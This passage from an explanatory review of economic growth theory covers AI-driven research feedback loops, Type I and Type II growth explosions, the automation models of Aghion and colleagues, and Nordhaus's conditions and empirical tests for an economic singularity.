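The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In their model, it rises with the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI researchers. The effect of one more index point on research equals that share multiplied by the value of a smarter AI relative to more copies of the old one. From older data, they estimate that one more point is worth the same as 15–30% more copies, so a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running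 AI to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

This explains much of the difference between the two papers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop while people still do most of the research, whereas Tadepalli asks where current trends would lead once AI does nearly all of it. The loop can be below the threshold today and cross it later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, which can rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

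Neither paper can settle whether the trends will hold. Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold, writing for METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason for doubt is that AI may be doing the easy part of the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. The evidence so far fits this model. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, though that estimate is very uncertain. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and their contributions were small.

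Progress in AI research might also fail to spread to other kinds of research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that make AI better at improving algorithms from broad abilities that raise output in the rest of the economy. They think an acceleration limited to narrow abilities is more likely in the near term, because AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer immediately. Software and mathematics could then advance very quickly while research that depends on slow experiments, such as breeding crops, continued much as before.

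## When automation makes growth explode

Faster AI research raises output only if machines can also turn the new knowledge into goods or into progress in other fields. Aghion and colleagues model four cases: machines make all goods, machines do all research, machines do part of both, and an AI improves its own intelligence. In each case, growth accelerates without limit for some parameter values.

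### Two kinds of explosion

In a Type I growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date, for example by doubling every 70 years. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This would happen if output doubled in 25 years, then in 12.5, then in 6.25 and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years.

Aghion and colleagues drew the distinction because writers who predicted a date for the "singularity" often meant different things by it. They read the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, as predicting a Type II event, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045, as apparently predicting a Type I event.

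Infinite output is physically impossible, but that is a weak objection. In a review of Aghion and colleagues for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, Philip Trammell argues that eternal exponential growth is presumably impossible too, and economists use it all the time. The labels describe how growth behaves until it reaches some limit. According to Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, it would reach that rate in about 430 years with steady 2% annual growth. On the Type II path above, it would do so less than four days before output became infinite.

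Both definitions also treat output as a single number. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, points out that measured growth is an average of the growth rates of individual goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If machines double the quantity of every existing good each year, but buyers spend 99% of their money on newer goods whose quantity grows 1% a year, measured growth is only about 2%. This problem doesn't arise in the four cases because they assume that the economy makes one kind of output.

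### Machines that make all goods

Once machines can do every task in goods production, labour is no longer scarce, and output is simply

Y = A × K

Each machine now adds as much as the last one, so capital accumulation alone keeps the economy growing. With a saving rate s, wear δ and ideas growing at rate g,

growth of output = g + s × A − δ

Growth now depends on the level of A, so it rises as long as A rises. Suppose the economy saves 24% of output, loses 5% of its machines a year, and starts with each machine producing 0.3 units a year. If A grows 1% a year, output grows 3.2% at first, 10.4% after 70 years and 24.8% after 140. This continuing acceleration is a Type I explosion. Nordhaus gets a similar acceleration, even if not every task is automated, by assuming that capital substitutes easily for labour.

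Growth can explode even if ideas don't grow at a constant rate. Trammell notes in his review that it still does when a fixed number of people do the research and ideas get harder to find, because A still rises without limit. But a Type I explosion like this can be very slow. With φ at −2 and ideas growing 1% a year at the start, the same economy would take 233 years to reach 9.5% growth and about 2,100 years to reach 24%.

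The calculation assumes that people keep saving the same share of their income. Seth Benzell, the other Unjournal reviewer, calls this the chapter's main omission, because automation can reduce the wages that young people save from, as in Sachs and Kotlikoff's model. Trammell and Korinek answer that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration if investors plan ahead and their willingness to postpone consumption does not collapse as they get richer. Suppose an investor earns 30% a year, discounts the future by 2% and, with a typical willingness to postpone consumption, raises consumption by half the difference, or 14% a year. If the return doubles to 60%, consumption grows 29% a year. This does not fully answer Benzell, because his savers are young workers with shrinking wages rather than investors who already own the machines.

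### Machines that do all the research

In the next case, people still make the goods, so output is A × L, but machines do every research task:

new ideas per year = K × A^φ

Aghion and colleagues begin with a shortcut. Savers invest a fixed share of output, and output is proportional to A, so A can stand in for K. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = A^φ

This is the simplest equation that can produce a singularity, and solving it takes three steps. The yearly change in A is A^(1+φ). It follows that the quantity A^(−φ) falls by exactly φ every year, whatever the value of A. When φ is positive, A becomes infinite on the day that this shrinking quantity reaches zero:

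date of infinity = 1 / (φ × A0^φ)

A0 is the initial stock of ideas and A0^φ is its initial growth rate, so growth explodes after 1/(φ × initial growth rate) years. Starting from 2% growth, that takes 50 years when φ is 1 and 100 years when φ is 0.5. When φ is 0, ideas keep growing 2% a year forever, and when φ is negative, growth slows.

| Year | Growth of ideas, φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
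|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 4% | 2.7% | 2% | 1% |
| 40 | 10% | 3.3% | 2% | 0.8% |
| 49 | 100% | 3.9% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 90 | past infinity | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Date of infinity | Year 50 | Year 100 | Never | Never |

In the column for φ = 1, growth stays below 5% for the first 30 years. In year 25 it is 4%, a rate many countries have had without any singularity.

In Romer's model, a fixed number of people can sustain constant growth only if φ is 1. When machines do the research, that threshold falls to 0, because better ideas also raise output, which can be used to build more research machines.

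*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) states a more general rule. Any quantity that grows at least as fast as this equation requires, with φ above 0, becomes infinite no later than the date the equation gives. Aghion and colleagues use the same reasoning to remove their shortcut and treat capital separately. If ideas and capital grew at the same rate, the ratio K/A and the growth rate of capital would stay constant, but the growth rate of ideas would keep rising with A^φ. Ideas must therefore eventually grow faster than capital. If we ignore wear and choose convenient units, the two growth rates multiply to A^φ, so the growth rate of ideas, the larger of the two, must exceed A^(φ/2). This is the simplest equation with half the exponent, so a Type II explosion still follows whenever φ is above 0.

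Estimates of φ for the whole economy are well below 0, so automating research alone would not produce an explosion, but it could produce a large one-off gain. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the human researchers now working. That stock has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in just over eight years. With φ at −2, a thousandfold rise in research effort would eventually make the stock of ideas ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, equal to about 116 years of growth at 2% a year. This is an upper limit, because the calculation assumes that every chip is used for research and that research requires only thinking.

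### Automating part of both

The third case interests economists most because people keep some of the work. It combines Zeira's Cobb-Douglas production function for goods with a similar one for research:

Y = A^η × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^b × R^λ × A^φ

Here α is the automated share of goods tasks, b is the automated share of research tasks, and η measures how strongly ideas raise output. The numbers of workers and researchers stay constant. Growth explodes, with output becoming infinite at a finite date, if

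[η/(1−α)] × [b/(1−φ)] > 1

The two brackets measure the two halves of a feedback loop between ideas and capital. If the stock of ideas rises by 1%, output rises, savers build more machines, and those machines raise output again, until capital has grown by η/(1−α) per cent. If capital rises by 1%, research speeds up until the stock of ideas has grown by b/(1−φ) per cent. The product of the two is the further percentage rise in ideas that a 1% rise produces after one round of the loop. With η at 1, φ at −2, α at one third and b at 0.3, it is 1.5 × 0.1, or 0.15, and the effect soon dies out. When the product is exactly 1, growth is constant, and when it is above 1, each round is larger than the last.

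In the chapter's example, α, b and φ are all one half, so the product is 2 × η and growth explodes if η is above one half, even though machines do only half the work in each sector. The requirement is much harder to meet with φ at −2. If η is 1 and machines do all the research, the product is 1/(3 × (1−α)), so growth explodes only if machines also do more than two thirds of goods tasks. The table gives the same threshold for other cases, with η at 1.

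| Share of research tasks automated | Goods tasks that machines must do, φ = −2 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | More than 92% | More than 75% | More than 50% |
| 50% | More than 83% | More than 50% | Any share above 0 |
| 100% | More than 67% | Any share above 0 | None |

Since α is also capital's share of income here, an economy with φ at −2 would reach the threshold only after labour's share had fallen below a third, and that fall would be visible in economic statistics.

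The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of λ/(1−φ). Trammell and Korinek cite a study by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that average researcher ability has fallen as research has drawn in a larger share of the population. Firms could avoid this decline by running many copies of their best AI. Correcting for the decline, they put λ/(1−φ) at about three fifths instead of one third. At three fifths, full automation of research would make growth explode once machines did 40% of goods tasks. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of US private business income at 42% in 2023, so on this estimate the economy would already be past the threshold when machines took over all research.

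That conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, being exactly 1. If σ is below 1, as most estimates suggest, growth explodes only when machines do every task, so the partial-automation case shows what is possible in principle but is a poor guide to the present economy.

Population and output once formed a similar loop. Trammell and Korinek explain that the same equations describe a world in which workers do everything and the population grows in proportion to output. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer used such a model to explain why population growth accelerated over a million years. The loop broke when people stopped having more children as they grew richer. Machines could restore it, because savers can turn extra output into more machines. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, starts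 its forecast from this argument.

### The corrected proof

The error Trammell found in the 2019 chapter was in its proof of the partial-automation condition. The proof used the method from the previous case, where multiplying the growth rates of ideas and capital cancelled out capital and left only A^φ. With partial automation, the product is K^(b+α−1) × A^(η+φ−1), so capital usually does not cancel. Multiplying the growth rates also adds the exponents, while the condition to be proved multiplies them. The proof concluded that ideas grow at least as fast as a certain power of A, a step that Jones's annotated copy of the chapter now marks as wrong.

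Trammell supplied a valid proof. Jones suspected there was a simpler one, and on 13 December 2025 he put the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. He published the model's answer in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026), and his annotated copy links to that answer and credits Trammell.

The new proof replaces the two variables with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). This removes the diminishing returns from each equation. Without wear, the yearly change in k depends only on a, and the yearly change in a depends only on k:

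change in k = c1 × a^n, where n = η/(1−φ)

change in a = c2 × k^m, where m = b/(1−α)

c1 and c2 are constants, and n × m is exactly the product in the condition. Combining the equations shows that, once a is large enough, it changes each year by at least a constant times a^(m(n+1)/(m+1)). This is the simplest equation once more. It produces infinity at a finite date when the exponent is above 1, which happens exactly when n × m is above 1. In the example with α, b and φ all at one half and η at 1, n is 2, m is 1 and the exponent is 1.5.

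A short remark in the proof shows that wear can delay the explosion but not prevent it, because wear removes a fixed fraction of the machines while investment eventually rises more than in proportion to their number. The condition for an explosion is the same as in 2019, and every conclusion Aghion and colleagues drew from it still holds.

### Intelligence that improves itself

Many futurists instead describe an AI that improves itself before it transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. The AI's productivity at cognitive tasks follows the simplest equation, so its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date if φ is above 0.

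This is the loop in software research from the previous section. With λ at 1, Tadepalli's central estimate of the return to research, 1.07, corresponds to a φ of about 0.065, and his estimate for language models, 1.89, corresponds to a φ of 0.47. If algorithmic efficiency were still growing 2.5-fold a year when AI took over all the research, the formula implies that it would become infinite in about 17 years with the first estimate and in a little over two years with the second. With a return of 1 or less, it would never become infinite. The formula is exact, but the date depends almost entirely on the return to research, which nobody has measured well.

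Unlimited intelligence need not mean unlimited output. It can affect the economy in two ways:

- *Through the production of goods.* If physical tasks are essential, they become the weak links, and output gets only a one-off rise, such as the 19% in Jones and Tonetti's example.
- *Through research.* A superintelligent AI might find ways to make physical tasks far more productive. If the yearly improvement in physical productivity rises with the AI's intelligence, physical productivity becomes infinite too, and so does output.

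The second result follows directly from the equation chosen for physical research. Aghion and colleagues say there are reasons to doubt this equation and suggest an alternative in which physical productivity has a fixed ceiling. Output then stays finite however intelligent the AI becomes.

### Tasks that stay with people

Aghion and colleagues raise four objections to the explosions in their own models, each directed at a different premise. The most familiar is that some essential tasks will remain with people. If they do, and σ is below 1, neither type of explosion can occur. This is the weak-link argument, and a draft of Jones and Tonetti's paper was subtitled *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*.

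One reply, *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, accepts that the slowest-improving task sets the long-run growth rate, but argues that partial automation can still cause a temporary burst. In Jones and Tonetti's example, perfecting 95% of tasks multiplies output by 3.6. If that took 20 years, it would add more than six percentage points a year to growth, and if it took 100 years, it would add about 1.3. The strength of the burst therefore depends on how quickly firms automate those tasks.

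In another reply, Trammell and Korinek argue that full automation can arrive even if machines stay expensive. As an economy accumulates capital, wages rise, and eventually the machines cost less than workers. Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does always costs $1 million, and capital earns a third of income. In their model, firms start buying such robots when the economy has $500,000 of capital per worker. If capital per worker is $250,000 now and grows 2% a year, that takes 35 years.

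The cost reply assumes that someone can build such a robot. It does not apply to tasks that no machine can do, or to services that people want from other people at any price. Those services hold back the rest of the economy if they are essential, as σ below 1 implies, but not if they can be a small and shrinking part of what people buy.

### What is in the pond

The negative estimates of φ suggest that the search for ideas may be slow even when machines do all of it. AI may lift the burden of knowledge, but fishing out would remain. In Aghion and colleagues' metaphor, AI solves a problem with the fishermen but does not change "what is in the pond". The same limit applies to an AI that searches for ways to improve itself.

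Trammell and Korinek give reasons why machines might get better returns to research than people do. Human researchers exchange information slowly, while a company can build one larger AI instead of many small ones, which could raise λ, the exponent on research effort. But they also give two reasons why returns could be worse. Some research depends on information that only ordinary economic activity generates, such as what workers learn on the job. And some experiments have to follow one another, so extra researchers soon add nothing. The growth of ideas would then be capped however many machines did the research. Economic data cannot rule this out, because the standard estimates give only the ratio λ/(1−φ), and λ and 1−φ could both be close to zero.

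Whether new ideas get harder to find matters much less once machines also make all the goods. In the partial-automation condition, the first bracket grows without limit as α approaches 1, so the product eventually exceeds 1 for any φ, as long as machines do some of the research. Trammell writes in a review that this result could have been the chapter's headline, and criticizes the chapter for not quite stating it.

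Suppose φ is −2, machines make all goods and do all research, and nothing wears out. If the stock of machines initially grows 10% a year and the stock of ideas 2.5%, then after 20 years there are 16 times as many machines and twice as many ideas, and the growth rates have doubled to 20% and 5%. Both stocks become infinite 40 years from the start. Ideas get much harder to find, but the number of machines looking for them grows even faster than the difficulty.

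The search objection is therefore strong against an explosion confined to research, but weak if machines can do everything. The exception is a hard ceiling on the growth of ideas, which rules out a Type II explosion even when machines can do everything, though growth still accelerates as in the Type I case.

### Natural laws

Even an economy without workers can be held back by inputs that improve slowly. Aghion and colleagues compare computing with power generation. Between the wartime codebreaking machine Colossus and the fastest supercomputer of 2016, computing speed rose by a factor of about 10^11. Power plants improved only modestly over the same period, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of a fuel's heat any engine can turn into work. A plant that converts 40% of the heat can never become more than 2.5 times as efficient. If electricity is essential and σ is below 1, superintelligence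 cannot push output to infinity by making everything else more productive.

But even if power plants can only become so efficient, the economy can keep adding more of them if machines can build and run them. Output then grows in proportion to capital, at a steady rate. The result is fast exponential growth, such as the 18% a year in Korinek and Suh's calibration, rather than a Type II explosion. Aghion and colleagues add that growth would still accelerate if machines could get even somewhat better at the hardest tasks.

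A fixed supply of land, minerals or energy is a tighter constraint, because nobody can build more of it. Trammell and Korinek say that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not noticeably rising. If it stayed at 5%, capital's share could rise to 95%. With φ at −2, growth would then explode as long as machines did more than 15% of research tasks.

In the longer run, resources may become harder to replace, which would raise their share of income. In Trammell and Korinek's model, growth keeps accelerating until that share is too high for the explosion condition to hold. If λ/(1−φ) is one third, this happens when resources receive a third of all income. Natural limits would therefore end an explosion, but only after resource owners' share of income had risen to several times its current level.

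Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect much lower growth than the equations allow. They think growth could rise towards the rate at which computing hardware accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year, but energy supply, cooling and the limits of chip miniaturisation could keep it lower. They believe enough investment can overcome some of these constraints. Their model assumes that energy will not be a bottleneck, so it cannot test whether it would be.

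### Creative destruction

The last objection is that AI may weaken the incentive to invent. An inventor earns profits only until someone else invents something better, and AI may shorten that period. In the appendix to their chapter, Aghion and colleagues model innovations that require two steps, one that machines can do and one that needs human researchers. Faster machines bring the next innovation sooner, so the reward for the human step falls. In the limit, innovations follow each other instantly, the reward is zero and growth tapers off.

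Suppose the human step costs $20 million and a successful innovation earns $10 million a year until the next one replaces it. If replacement takes five years, the inventor earns $50 million and the human step is worth paying for. If AI cuts the interval to one year, the inventor earns only $10 million and nobody pays for the human step. Innovations therefore cannot arrive more than once every two years, however fast the machines become.

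Automating the human step would not necessarily remove the problem. Trammell and Korinek note that many models of this type already treat capital as the only input to research, yet growth does not explode in them. Growth is limited because investors must expect enough time to recover their costs.

This objection depends on institutions more than on technology, because it assumes that a newcomer can take the old inventor's profits without paying for them. Under the compensation rule in Acemoglu and Restrepo's main model, the reward would not vanish this way. Governments could also pay for research that no firm finds profitable. Trammell adds in his review that stealing or copying ideas could face its own bottlenecks, a possibility the chapter leaves out.

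Even if competition held the growth of ideas to a constant rate, the Type I explosion that follows when machines make all goods would still happen, because it needs only some growth in ideas and continued investment. With ideas growing 1% a year, growth in the economy described at the start would still pass 10% a year after about 70 years.

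## Nordhaus's condition for a singularity

Most of the explosions described so far require machines to take over tasks from people, but in Nordhaus's singularity they take over none. Machines only have to keep improving, provided firms can readily use them in place of everything else (σ above 1). Two earlier writers gave opposite answers to the question of whether thinking machines would speed up growth.

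### Simon and Hanson

Herbert Simon set out his view in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965). That November, the sociologist Daniel Bell reported in The New York Review of Books that Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. Part of the conservative case was comparative advantage. Suppose computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time spent on dictation saves 100 hours of stenography but could have saved 1,000 hours of bookkeeping, so firms will employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have work, but it doesn't limit growth, and if computers become cheap enough, firms will use them for dictation too.

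His case about growth rests on a simple equation, which Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), a post on an economics blog, works through step by step. An economy makes one good, which people either consume or save as capital. One unit of it takes *a* hours of labour and *b* units of capital, and competition drives its cost to its price, which is 1:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

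Here w is the wage and r the interest rate. Simon argued that savers would supply all the capital firms wanted at a roughly constant interest rate, so the gains from better technology had to go to wages. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.4 and the interest rate is 5%. The wage is then 1.16. If new machines halve the capital that a unit requires, the wage rises to 1.58. If they cut it to zero, the wage reaches its maximum of 2, because every unit still takes half an hour of labour.

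In this equation, wages can keep growing only if *a* keeps falling. Simon expected technology to keep advancing at about its past pace. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, he projected average income of $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046, which is steady growth of about 3.5% a year.

Simon's forecast conflicts with his belief that computers would do anything a person can. Firms could then produce without labour, so *a* would be zero. If a unit of output then takes half a unit of capital, the equation holds only at an interest rate of 100%. At 5%, anyone could borrow, build machines and nearly double the money, so investment would soar. Nordhaus attributes the conflict to Simon's assumption of a nearly constant capital share, but the assumption of a constant interest rate also fails.

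Robin Hanson reached the opposite conclusion in a 2001 working paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. In his model, machines complement people when they improve at jobs they already do, and replace people when they take over new jobs. Wages rise early on because the first effect dominates. Eventually computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, and the economy's growth rate rises tenfold or more. Nordhaus lists the paper in his references but does not discuss it, and in his model machines only improve and do not take over new jobs.

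### Substitution between goods

Nordhaus argues that fast progress in computing matters for total growth only if information can readily replace what he calls "stuff", such as labour, energy and natural resources. Otherwise, he writes, that progress will "eventually be irrelevant to the economy". Information could replace stuff in what people buy or in how firms produce.

Suppose people buy only information and handicrafts, and the same input makes both. Productivity grows 10% a year in information and not at all in handicrafts. Total consumption then grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by what people spend on each good. The weights change according to

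growth of (information's share / handicrafts' share) = (σ − 1) × (difference in productivity growth)

If σ is 1.25, the ratio of information spending to other spending grows 2.5% a year. Nordhaus starts information's share of total spending at 2%. After ten years the share is 2.6%, and the increase adds only 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. At that pace information would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending, and consumption would then grow 5% a year.

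Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria", the opposite of the cost disease. It cannot raise growth above 10%, because information's share of spending cannot exceed 100%. Buying more information also does not increase the input used to produce it.

### Three cases in production

When firms use information to produce, output feeds back into growth, because they invest part of it in more computers. Nordhaus has output depend on labour and on effective capital, A × K. K is information capital and A is its productivity, which grows at a constant rate h. He counts every other input as labour. With a constant workforce, the growth-accounting equation becomes

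growth of Y = α × (h + growth of K)

where α is capital's share of income. The outcome depends on what happens to α as effective capital multiplies:

- *σ below 1.* Capital gets cheaper faster than firms increase their use of it, so α falls towards zero. Growth in output per worker fades to nothing, however fast computers improve.
- *σ equal to 1.* α stays constant, and growth settles at α × h/(1−α). With h at 10%, that is 5% a year if α is one third and 0.5% if α is 5%.
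- *σ above 1.* α rises towards 1. Labour matters less and less, and output approaches a fixed multiple of effective capital, Y = c × A × K.

In the last case, each machine produces c × A, so capital grows at s × c × A − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is wear, and

growth of Y = h + s × c × A − δ

Since A grows 10% a year, the middle term doubles every seven years, so the growth rate keeps rising. This is a Type I explosion. The formula has the same form as the one for an economy in which machines make all the goods. Nordhaus's model has no research sector, and its computers improve 10% a year whatever the rest of the economy does.

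A σ barely above 1 is enough only because this improvement never stops. Growiec and Prettner point out that when growth comes from accumulating capital alone, σ may have to exceed 1 by some margin. In the production function that introduced σ, for example, σ has to be above about 1.8 if the saving rate is 24%, capital wears out at 5% a year and A stays at 1. With a lower σ, machines working almost alone produce too little to replace those that wear out.

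### The simulation

The result surprised Nordhaus so much that he checked it with a simulation, the same one in which wages explode. With capital improving 10% a year and σ at 1.25, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%.

A similar calculation shows how much the outcome depends on σ. Each economy in the table starts with capital worth three times output and a capital share of one third, saves 24% of its output, and loses 5% of its capital a year.

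| Year | Growth, σ = 0.8 | Growth, σ = 1 | Growth, σ = 1.25 | Capital's share, σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 33% |
| 20 | 2.7% | 4.8% | 7.4% | 47% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 64% |
| 60 | 0.8% | 5.0% | 30% | 84% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 108% | 98% |

The timing is less certain than the pattern. If capital improves 5% a year instead of 10%, growth takes nearly 120 years to pass 20%, compared with about 50. The table also treats all capital as information capital, although most capital is buildings and ordinary equipment. A smaller starting share for information capital would delay the explosion further.

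Energy limits might prevent a singularity altogether. Nordhaus replies that the early computer ENIAC needed about 55 watts for each calculation per second, while a modern desktop does 10 trillion a second on 75 watts, and that energy use per calculation has recently fallen about as fast as computers have improved. This answers the objection for growth in A, but the number of machines also grows, by about 100% a year in year 80 of the last case in the table, and each machine needs power.

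### Substitution within tasks

Nordhaus's σ is one number for the whole economy, but machines can replace people completely in one task while remaining poor substitutes for them overall. His paper gives the example of "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. They were in great demand in the nineteenth century, but the demand disappeared when calculating machines arrived around 1900. Firms still needed people to decide what to add up and what to do with the answer.

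In the task models, σ measures only how well one task can replace another, with the automated share β held fixed. If σ is 0.3, output per worker has a ceiling even with unlimited machines. When half the tasks are automated, that ceiling is 2.7 times what a worker could produce without machines. It is 27 times at 90% and 720 times at 99%. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling, and automating all of them removes it. Output is then A × K, whatever the value of σ. Growiec and Prettner describe this as people and machines switching from complements to substitutes.

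Nordhaus comes close to this condition in his closing remarks, where he says that a singularity would require AI to take on all human activities, including reading bedtime stories to children. But that is a condition on β, which his model doesn't contain. With σ at 1.25, the economy could grow without limit while people still read the bedtime stories.

### Runaway growth when tasks are complements

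Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build a model in which β rises because of ordinary production. Every unit of work on a task, by a person or a machine, adds data about that task, and the data make machines better at it:

machine productivity in task i = f_i × D_i^η

D_i is the data on task i, f_i measures how useful they are, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the benefit of extra data diminishes. In most of the numerical examples η is 0.2, so doubling the data makes a machine about 15% more productive. Data never wear out, workers' productivity stays constant, and firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper.

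If σ is below 1, automation cannot stop at 60% of tasks, or at any other share below 100%. Machines keep improving at the tasks they already do, so their output gets cheaper and the cost of capital falls relative to wages. They also get better at the remaining tasks, because the people doing them generate data. At some point a machine becomes cheaper than a worker for the next task. In Nordhaus's model a σ below 1 makes growth fade, but here it leads firms to automate the remaining tasks.

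But if substitution is so easy that σ is above 1/η (5 in the example), firms concentrate their machines on the tasks with the most data and may never automate the others. This exception disappears if data on each task help with every other task, directly or through other tasks.

With a fixed number of machines the process is very slow. When η is 0.2, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls with the fourth root of time, so halving it takes 16 times as long as the process has already run. Saving changes this. In a simplified version, all tasks are alike, nothing wears out and machines do all the work, so output is D^η × K. Each year's output Y adds Y to the stock of data and s × Y to the stock of machines. In the long run K is therefore s × D, and

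change in D = s × D^(1+η)

This is the simplest equation from the models of automated research, with η in place of φ. Since η is above 0, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If data grow 5% a year at the start and η is 0.2, that takes 100 years. The limited number of workers does not prevent this, because machines can do every task from the beginning, though badly, and output never falls below what machines alone would produce. Farboodi and colleagues prove the result with wear included and without requiring σ to be above 1. The result is a Type II explosion, which is stronger than Nordhaus's result because machines improve faster as output grows instead of at a fixed rate.

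The model still assumes substitution, but now within each task, where machines and workers are perfect substitutes and no task is entirely beyond machines. A single group of essential tasks that machines could never do would restore the ceiling. The link from data to productivity is also uncertain. It is based on how language models' errors shrink as training data grow, and Farboodi and colleagues call it a substantial assumption that economic productivity follows the same pattern.

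### What past values of σ can show

Jones and Tonetti treat past estimates of σ as an upper limit on substitution between tasks, because firms also automate more tasks as capital gets cheaper. An example shows how far an estimate can exceed the true value. In the economy with 100 workers and 200 machines, half the tasks are automated, σ between tasks is 0.5 and capital's share of income is 33%. The number of machines then doubles, and an economist who assumes that β stayed the same works out σ from the new capital share.

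| Automated share afterwards | Capital's share afterwards | σ that the economist infers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.5 |
| 55% | 27% | 0.7 |
| 60% | 36% | 1.2 |
| 65% | 46% | 4.7 |

The true σ between tasks is 0.5 in every row. In the third row, the economist would estimate almost exactly the value that Nordhaus uses in his simulation, and might predict an explosion. An estimate above 1 supports that prediction only if firms keep automating new tasks. If they stopped, adding more machines would lower capital's share and growth would fade.

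An estimate below 1 is weak evidence against a singularity. It suggests that improving machines at the tasks they already do will not make growth explode, but it doesn't show whether machines will take over the remaining tasks. Nordhaus's condition could still hold if σ were defined more broadly, to include the automation that cheaper machines bring about, but this broader σ would depend on how fast firms automate, which can change. Nordhaus sees no reason why σ should be constant over time.

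## Nordhaus's tests and what they show now

Past estimates of σ cannot show whether a singularity is coming, so Nordhaus also looked for signs of one in ordinary economic statistics. In his 2017 draft, he applied one test to what Americans buy and six to how American firms produce, using data that end between 2012 and 2015.

### What consumers buy

Nordhaus first looked for his "cost euphoria", in which buyers shift their spending towards the goods that get cheaper fastest. He used data on 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. For each period he estimated how a category's share of spending changed with its relative price. The coefficient equals 1 − σ, so a positive coefficient means σ is below 1.

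For 1948–69 the coefficient is 0.90, which implies a σ of only 0.1. For 1929–48 it is 0.25, which implies a σ of 0.75, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1. The coefficient varies a lot, but in general the categories with the fastest price falls have lost a little of their share. This shift slows the growth of total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The effect is small because the shares of fast-improving and slow-improving industries barely changed in the last two decades of the data.

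Six information categories, including telephones, internet services and video, behaved differently as a group. Their prices fell steadily and their combined share rose in every period. But Nordhaus found no consistent pattern of elastic demand when he compared the six with each other.

### Six tests of production

| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result | Time until growth passes 20% a year |
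|---|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | His own estimates run from 0.5 to 1.3 | Ambiguous | None given |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None given |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and 0.47 since 2000 | Positive | 100 years, plus or minus 20 |
| The capital–output ratio is rising ever faster | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative | None given |
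| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising, most strongly in intellectual property such as software | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Productivity is accelerating outside the information industries, a sign of hidden progress | No general acceleration between 1987 and 2014 | Negative | None given |

Nordhaus concludes that the singularity is not near. He counts the two positive results as weak, because both trends are so slow.

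The first test has a long and inconclusive literature behind it. Kenneth Arrow and colleagues generally found values of σ below 1 in 1961, and Ernst Berndt's estimates of 1976 clustered around 1.2. Robert Chirinko's survey of 2008 put the weight of the evidence below 1. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman arrived at about 1.25, while Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval found 0.7 for US manufacturing. Nordhaus's own estimates for US business suggest one reason for the disagreement:

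| Period | σ if technology improves capital and labour equally | σ if one of them may improve faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–2014 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 1948–65 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| 1965–2014 | 1.19 | 0.83 |

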